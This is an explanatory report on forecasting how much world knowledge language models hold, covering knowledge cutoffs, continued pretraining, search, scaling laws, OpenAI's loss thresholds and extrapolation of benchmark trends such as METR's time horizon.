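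A model often gives no warning that an answer is outdated. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed medical attention. The model answered using older, less protective American standards. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, probably after the model's training text ended.

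A later cutoff should give a model knowledge of more recent events, though models often know little about the last year or two before their cutoff. People keep writing about an event long afterward, in trial reports, biographies and encyclopedia articles. If the training text ends a month after the event, it contains only the first news stories. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that older models gave worse answers about 2017 to 2020 than about earlier years, and suggests that the newer facts were not yet common enough in the training text.

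Pęzik and colleagues looked for the dates after which models know less about the news. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which each tested model's average score suddenly dropped.

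| Model | Stated cutoff | Average score, by date of event |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 1.67 until November 2024, then a steep fall |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, then 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | 1.11 until February 2023, 0.88 until May 2024, then 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | 0.72 until September 2023, then 0.19 |

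Claude Sonnet 4 knew less about the last two years before its cutoff than about earlier events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it mainly on text from before early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer text. The evidence is ambiguous because Sonnet 4 also declined more questions, 47% in the second period compared with 29% in the first. If declined questions scored zero, it was about equally accurate in both periods on the questions it answered, averaging about 1.75. It may have declined more often because it was more cautious about recent events. Grok 4's score stayed level, which shows that a model can cover events well almost up to its cutoff.

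Knowledge also lags behind the stated date because new web crawls contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses near-copies. If ten old copies of an article name one mayor and a single new copy names her successor, the model may well learn the old name better. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which version each model predicted best. They call that version's date the effective cutoff. The training text for a model called RedPajama included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

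*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its official cutoff. Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok 4 gave a date a year before its official cutoff, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave one almost three years too early. A forecast about how current a model is should therefore use dated questions instead of the cutoff stated by the developer or the model.

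### Updating a finished model

A developer can continue training an old model on recent text instead of training a new one from scratch. This may overwrite what the model's parameters already store.

In *TiC-LM*, Jeffrey Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of such updates by training models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Models that trained only on each new month became much worse at predicting older pages. When the researchers mixed in text from earlier months, the updated models nearly matched the loss of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing power. But for PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly, mixing in older text made predictions worse.

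Lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about the news. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on educational web pages collected after its cutoff, then asked true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.043 for events after the original cutoff and by 0.027 for earlier ones. The models probably improved on older events because more than half of the web addresses in the new crawls had appeared in earlier crawls. Their average score on thirteen general tests barely changed.

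Choosing the text well mattered more than having a lot of it. A carefully selected 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader 40 billion. Results also varied by model. OLMo2-7B, originally trained on about 600 tokens per parameter, gained 0.09, while Llama 3.2 1B, trained on up to 9,000 per parameter, got slightly worse. Heavy training may make a model harder to update, but the two models also differ in design and training text, and another heavily trained Llama model didn't fit the pattern. If heavy training is the cause, developers of cheap, heavily trained chatbots will benefit least from this method.

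Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from articles published after the last of the new training text, so the models could not have read those articles or any others from that time. Scores still rose by 0.028 on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hadn't just memorized pages. It also means much of the 0.043 gain may come from more recent background knowledge, or from getting better at this type of question, rather than from storing the events themselves.

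### Answering with search

Search avoids the storage problem by putting the relevant text into the prompt. Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. Patel estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage per token of training text but uses about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory per token in the prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. This compares storage space, not useful information, but it helps explain why a model can garble a page it saw in training and quote the same page accurately from the prompt.

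Search can also hide large differences in how much knowledge models have stored. If a model answers a share *k* of questions from memory, and search finds the answer to a share *s* of the rest, its total score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*s*. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly without search, and the small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16%. If search found the answers to 90% of the questions each model missed, then without storing any new facts, the models would score about 97% and 92%, and the gap would shrink from 51 points to 5.

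The 90% is an assumption, and measuring the real figure takes care. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports separate scores for closed-book answers and for search, but the two parts use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show how much search helps. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same questions with and without search, and count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

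Search almost eliminates some failures of recall. A model that can't recall who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is can search for her name. But it still needs stored knowledge because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. If a cardiologist asks about "MS", a model that knows only multiple sclerosis will search for the wrong disease, because in cardiology the letters often mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

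A model must also recognize that it needs to search. The question about lead in factory workers' blood doesn't mention a date or a recent event, so a model could easily answer from memory without checking whether the limit had changed. A test of whether a chatbot stays up to date should include questions like this one, which give no sign that a search is needed. Stored knowledge also saves time and money, since every search adds a delay and more text to process.

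### A small model that looks things up

If search can supply facts, developers might not need to store as many in the model. Karpathy argues that pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills a model with knowledge and teaches it general methods for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

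He thinks this core might need only a billion parameters. He says most web pages in a training set are garbage, so today's models use much of their capacity memorizing them. Larger models could help select better training text and then teach a small model directly. He predicts that in 20 years people will be able to have a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model that looks up the facts it lacks. He concedes that the model would need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't think.

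Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests while their recall of obscure facts has stood still, which supports his view that reasoning and factual recall can be separated. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that a Gemma model with about 3 billion parameters scores around 65% on MMLU, while the original GPT-3, which was 58 times larger, scored 44%. Small models have improved partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities contain much more information than the single token that came next in the original text.

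Goedecke nevertheless doubts that the most useful models will ever know almost nothing. People learn general methods from particular cases, so a model that loses the cases may lose the methods too. Good reasoning may also need broad concepts that don't fit into a small model. He cites research by Anthropic in which a small model had an internal pattern for "dog", while a larger one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". Even if a small model with little knowledge works, users may prefer a larger one that works better.

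The gpt-oss-120b model partly resembles the model Karpathy proposed, though it isn't small. Jackson and colleagues found that it did well on a composite test of general ability and poorly on AA-Omniscience. It often answers questions when it lacks the knowledge to do so. Pęzik and colleagues found that it declined only 32% of questions about events after its effective cutoff, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. A model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge is unlikely to search for the missing information. Small models can learn to detect such gaps, as MiniCPM5-1B's hallucination rate of 1% shows, but Karpathy's proposal needs a model that can also reason well.

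His approach would also make closed-book forecasts harder. If developers decided that customers preferred a cheap model with a good search tool, the best closed-book scores could stop rising even though larger models could still store more. That hasn't happened, since the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience kept rising until at least September 2026.

### GPT-4.5 and the cost of size

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-4.5, which was larger than its earlier models, although the company has not published the model's parameter count. The extra pretraining seems to have improved recall, since GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

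But customers wanted more than recall. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. OpenAI had found that training a model to reason improved it at a much lower cost.

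A shortage of chips also contributed. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend, its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, which he thought would have occupied around half of those chips for three months. OpenAI needed the same chips to answer users' questions and run experiments.

GPT-4.5 therefore shows that a developer may have better uses for its chips than a model that knows more, not that larger models had stopped learning facts. Transformer expected the balance to shift back toward larger pretraining runs as new data centers opened and reasoning training became more expensive. You's estimate was that the first new run of 10²⁷ operations would come in 2027. If he is right, a closed-book forecast that ends in December 2027 could depend on whether a developer finishes and releases that model by then.

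## From training loss to particular skills

Before a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, a developer can estimate the model's loss, but estimating what the model will know is much harder. Two models with the same loss can have different skills, and a small fall in loss can bring anything from no visible change to a large jump in a test score.

### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known scaling law. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

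*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect predictor couldn't be certain of the next token after "My sister's name is". *A* / *N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B* / *D*^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. Both terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but more and more slowly.

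Other researchers later corrected the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. The constants also depend on the training text, so a forecaster can't apply one dataset's constants to another. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a set for C4, a public collection of filtered web pages: *E* is about 1.87, *A* about 521, *B* about 1,488, and α and β are both about 0.353.

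With these constants, the formula can compare two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would perform better with about the same computing power, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's computing power, with parameters and text increased by the same factor.

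| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.048 | 0.133 | 2.050 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.025 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's computing power | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.052 | 0.052 | 1.973 |

The totals include *E* and are only illustrations, since neither Gopher nor Chinchilla was trained on C4 alone. Gopher's total is higher because it had too little text for its size. At a fixed training budget, the best split between model size and text is where the benefit of a slightly larger model would be cancelled by the harm of training it on less text. This happens when α*A* / *N*^α equals β*B* / *D*^β. If α and β are equal, the two extra losses must also be equal at this point, as they nearly are for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness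 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter is then the same at every budget. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula also shows that a shortage of text would limit how far the loss can fall. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.947, because only the size term would disappear.

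Ten times more computing power reduces the two extra losses by a third but the total by only 0.05. The estimated difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is half that, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right token from 12.9% to 13.2%. Chinchilla nevertheless scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the two models' losses alone.

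### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used this kind of regularity to forecast the loss of GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models and extended it to the computing power used to train GPT-4. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as "predictable scaling", in which a developer uses small runs to forecast both training statistics and test results, and can then plan a large run.

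A developer is well placed to make such a forecast because it can train the small models on the same kind of text as the large one, with the same design and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). An outsider usually doesn't know the kind of text, the design or the tokenizer.

A formula that fits small training runs well may still forecast larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on runs larger than those used to fit it. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in computing power grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had designed the formula mainly to choose between more parameters and more text. An error that raises every predicted loss by the same amount makes the forecasts wrong without affecting that choice.

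### Pachocki's thresholds

In his November 2026 post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki used loss as a guide to when new abilities will appear. The table gives his approximate loss figures and the typical probability of the right token that each implies.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful reasoning in written steps |
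| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues from the history of earlier models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 each set a record for predicting text at the time. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could reliably write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4's ability to reason in steps led OpenAI to train models specifically for reasoning.

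His most striking case is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results started when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Former mathematicians at the company saw a Slack thread fill with answers to questions they had long thought about.

Pachocki doesn't name that model, and the post doesn't include a success rate. In August, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, discussed OpenAI's announcement about an internal version of Astra, which may or may not be the same model. OpenAI claimed that this version had solved ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Solving ten problems out of twelve would show much greater ability than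 solving ten out of a thousand.

He also wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. They would not train past a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

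### The test text is OpenAI's own code

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text behind these figures as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, held out from training. A model can get better at predicting this code by learning programming languages and the habits of OpenAI's engineers, so none of the figures measures general knowledge.

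The use of code also explains why the figures can be below 1.87, the loss that the formula for C4 gives for even a perfect predictor. Much of a program is predictable, since a programmer has to close every bracket and repeat every variable name exactly. Losses on different texts are on different scales, so a fall of 0.1 on code isn't equivalent to a fall of 0.1 on C4.

Pachocki chose code because OpenAI currently relies most on the numbers for code. He concedes that these numbers are a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of those models' training data. The same caution applies to forecasting world knowledge, for which loss measured on encyclopedia articles, or on the names and dates in them, would be more useful.

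Pachocki acknowledges four other limits. Developers use different training and test texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, because reasoning in steps greatly improves ability without lowering the loss. Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go, since nobody knows how much of the code is inherently unpredictable.

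Because the minimum loss (*E* in the scaling law) is unknown, it is very hard to tell how far away the next threshold is. Suppose the loss on code above the minimum falls by a third for every tenfold increase in computing power, as it does in the C4 example, and developers make no other improvements. If the minimum is 0.50, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would take about eight times more computing power. If the minimum is 0.65, it would take about 1,600 times more. Pachocki expects a given fall in loss to bring a larger leap in ability as models approach the minimum, but he can't say how much larger without knowing the minimum.

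### Objections from outside

Some critics doubt that the figures are comparable even between OpenAI's own models. thezvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same line of code equally well, each with a total penalty of 8. The loss is 0.8 if the tokenizer splits the line into ten tokens, but 1.0 if it splits the line into eight. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, an uncorrected graph would understate the progress after GPT-4.

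Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total penalty by the length of the original text. In the example, both models would score about 0.29. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's model, because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use OpenAI's test text. MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent researchers could give both base models the same knowledge tests to see whether models with similar loss on code also have similar knowledge.

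In OpenAI's graph, the loss barely changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then falls steeply in 2026. A forecaster who had extended the flat part would have expected little from pretraining in 2026. Pachocki attributes the steep part mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to AI systems doing research. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text.

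According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low loss doesn't prove that a model is accurate. One reason is that a model lowers its loss by predicting what people write, which is sometimes false. If most web pages repeat a myth about Napoleon's height, a good predictor gives the myth a high probability.

The most serious objection concerns the loss thresholds at which abilities appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted them, and Pachocki concedes this. thezvi adds that the mathematical breakthrough may have coincided with the loss of 0.76 without being caused by it, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. OpenAI could check by giving models with different losses the same reasoning training and the same problems. Until someone publishes such a test, the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematical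 ability rests on one observation.

### Why the same loss can go with different skills

Rare facts hardly affect a model's average loss over all tokens. Suppose ten tokens in a text of 10,000 are obscure names or dates, and a new model raises its probability for each from 1% to 50%. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.7, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only about 0.004. A slight improvement in predicting commas could lower the average by the same amount.

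Loss is still a good guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size, design or tokenizer. OpenAI's models don't meet that condition over several years, since the company has at least added newer text.

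Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* how different training data can disrupt the relationship between a model's loss and its scores on particular tasks. They reused results from models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. They measured each model's loss on ordinary web pages and on code in 100 programming languages, then compared the losses with scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description of everyday events.

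When loss was measured on web pages, the C4 and RedPajama collections seemed equally good, because models with the same loss had the same HellaSwag scores. When it was measured on code, C4 seemed much better, because its models scored higher than RedPajama models whose loss was the same or even lower. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on web pages, but C4 looked better when it was measured on code.

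The models and their scores were the same, and only the text used to measure loss had changed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it predict code well without being correspondingly better at ordinary language. OpenAI's figures could mislead in the same way. If a developer adds more code to its training text, its models' loss on code may fall a lot while their knowledge of geography stays the same.

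### Sudden abilities

Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary of the debate, Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that on some tasks, models below a certain size score no better than chance, and only larger ones improve. If these abilities really arise without warning, nobody can forecast them from smaller models.

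Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
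|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a ten-token answer that counts only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy per token improves from 50% to 70%, its score goes from zero right answers to about three, which a forecaster could easily dismiss as luck. A smaller improvement, from 80% to 95%, raises the score from 11 to 60. A researcher who gave credit for each correct token would see steady progress throughout.

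Users still see a sudden jump in usefulness, though, because a computer program with one wrong token in ten may not run at all. Someone who needs working programs gets almost nothing from a model at 70% and a lot from one at 95%. Schaeffer's argument gives forecasters a way to see the jump coming, if they measure the probability of each correct token instead of scoring only complete answers. Developers can do this with their own models, but outsiders can't get those probabilities from many commercial chatbots.

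The effect is probably weaker for simple facts than for long calculations. "Ouagadougou" may take several tokens, but a model that has produced the first one will almost certainly get the rest right, so the chance of a correct answer is close to the chance of a correct first token. A ten-step calculation can go wrong at any step. A forecaster should therefore expect more sudden jumps in mathematics and programming than in closed-book recall.

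Better scoring hasn't settled the dispute. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that choosing metrics carefully removes some irregularity but not all, and Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". One possible reason is that a model sometimes learns a new method, such as carrying digits in addition, rather than getting slightly better at an old one. A curve fitted to models without the new method then can't describe models that have it.

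Schaeffer's remedy also requires the forecaster to know which ability to measure. It can't be used for the abilities Pachocki expects at 0.68 to 0.70, because he doesn't know what they are and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

### How often a clean law holds

To find out how common irregular results are, Lourie and colleagues went back to a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had tested language models on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's results followed a simple curve:

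*y* = *a* · exp(*c* · *x*) + *b*

Here *x* is a model's loss, *y* measures its performance on the task, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to that task. If a curve fitted to small models also describes larger ones, a forecaster can predict a larger model's loss and use the curve to calculate its score.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed the curve closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups. On some tasks, models did worse as their loss fell. On others, performance changed direction, improved too noisily to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The tasks were well known, so the irregular results weren't confined to obscure tests.

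Performance on a task may follow a predictable curve in one study but not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance went up and down in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the later one. The earlier study offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.

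On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the later study showed no trend, but the earlier one did. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of losses among the later study's models. Some tasks that seem unpredictable may therefore only need to be tested on models with a wider range of losses.

The 39% comes from one set of tasks and models, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. The later study's models had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Many tests are too hard for models that small, so the models' scores mostly reflect guessing. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better methods could make forecasts more reliable. Still, their result shows that forecasters can't assume a clean law exists. Before predicting scores on a particular test, they have to show that its past scores have followed a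 curve.

### Predicting scores directly from computing power

Zhang and colleagues estimated, without using loss, what test score a developer can expect after pretraining a model with a given amount of computing power and then applying the post-training methods current at the time. Their data covered about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, released between 2022 and 2026.

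Models pretrained with the same amount of computation can have very different scores, partly because of differences in post-training. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated, for each amount of computation, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They didn't use the highest score because a single odd model can determine it. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The researchers didn't investigate why, but a model can reach such a score if it's trained on the test questions.

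For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve that rises with the logarithm of computing power and then levels off. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and checked the curve fitted to each period against models from the next. The table shows the estimated score for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is a little less than twice the number used to train Chinchilla and about 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

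| Test | What it mainly involves | Score at 10²⁴ operations | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, with some reasoning | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less well |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, scores kept rising |

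On the four tests where the curve held, the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is only weak evidence that the curve was accurate, because if it had been far too high, every new model would have fallen below it and the error would still have been only two points. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalizes a curve for being too high. On that measure, averaged over all six tests, the S-shaped curve based on computing power had about 21% less error than a flat line that ignored it.

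Mathematics scores kept rising at the same level of computing power because developers were finding better ways to use it. Among models released up to March 2026, those with the most computing power made most of the gains on MATH Level 5. Leaked test questions could also raise mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in 90 models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, though they couldn't rule out a modest effect.

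### How the knowledge-heavy test fared

MMLU-Pro was among the more predictable tests. Models that had only been pretrained scored nearly as well on it as the best post-trained models with the same computing power, but they scored far worse than those models on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A new post-training method can therefore invalidate a forecast about mathematics more easily than one about academic knowledge.

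Model size also mattered more for knowledge than for math. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that 13-billion-parameter models could reach at the start and end of the period their data covered. On MATH Level 5, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%, which left larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, still well below the scores of the best large models. This fits the evidence that obscure facts take up parameters in a way that methods don't.

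The rise from 15% to 52% can be consistent with the finding that the curve for MMLU-Pro did not move. The curve relates scores to computing power, and developers can use more of it on a 13-billion-parameter model by training it on more text. The two estimates also cover different lengths of time. Some of the rise probably also reflects better reasoning, which many MMLU-Pro questions require.

These results give only limited support to a forecast of the closed-book claim. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and Zhang and colleagues did not use SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience. Their main checks also compared old and new models only within the same range of computing power. They showed that a curve can remain accurate for models released a few months later, but did not show that it can predict a model far larger than any in the data.

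Among commercial models whose computing power is publicly known or estimated, the researchers found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose with computing power along a similar curve. Scores on MATH Level 5 showed no such pattern. A forecaster could reasonably fit this kind of curve to closed-book scores, but would need to test it on models larger than those used for the fit. The forecaster would also have to estimate when a developer will use that much computing power.

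## Extending a trend into the next year

A forecaster can skip the estimate of computing power by plotting the best scores against the dates when models came out and extending the line. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, for example, the best accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in September 2026, or 2.8 points a month. A straight line at that rate would pass 100% by September 2027. An S-shaped curve avoids this because it flattens as it approaches 100%. To fit one, the forecaster converts each accuracy *A* to its log-odds, ln(*A* / (1 − *A*)), extends a straight line through the results, and converts back. The log-odds are −0.45 for 39% and 0.71 for 67%. Another year at the same rate gives about 2.1, or an accuracy of 89%.

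If the line starts in April 2026 instead, when the best accuracy was 57%, the prediction is about 85%. Both predictions are only illustrations, because the test is barely a year old and part of the early rise was probably a rebound caused by how Artificial Analysis chose the questions.

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover many more years. Neither measures world knowledge, but their history shows how trend lines can go wrong.

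### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mainly on software tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then gave the same tasks to the models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve to each model's results:

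chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped function from Smith and colleagues' recall formula. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 estimates, so it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours and 20 minutes. The model itself may have needed much less time.

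METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. A straight line on this plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *d* days, a horizon of *h* grows to *h* × 2^(*n*/*d*) after *n* days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show progress over many years. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting many models and tests on one scale:

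score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. These values come from a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its α to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a test with the same α but a difficulty of 2.6, it predicts 27% and 51%, so the harder test separates the two models much better. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

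Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also tested the trend by extending it from the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after that date. They chose the date to make the test difficult, so the small error is encouraging, but it is only one test.

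The index is a poor guide to world knowledge. Its 38 tests include some on facts, such as TriviaQA and MMLU, but the researchers think the collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4.5, whose strength was factual recall, scores 2.09 for capability, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting.

A model's capability on this scale predicts its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so the researchers could convert one into the other. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The ends of the confidence interval give yearly multiples of about 5 and 12. The gap between these two forecasts widens every year, and after three years the longer predicted horizon would be eleven times the shorter one.

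### Which years to include

The choice of starting year can matter more than the uncertainty around any single trend line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, increasing the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR calculated doubling times for different periods. The last column of the table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and shows the best model's predicted horizon under each doubling time in November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5's release.

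| Models included | Doubling time | Predicted horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The predictions from the longest and shortest periods differ almost fivefold, although they use the same set of measurements. A longer period provides more data, so one unusual model affects the fit less, but it also includes years when developers trained models differently. Including the older models makes the forecast too low if growth sped up lastingly in 2024, while leaving them out makes it too high if 2024 and 2025 were just unusually good years.

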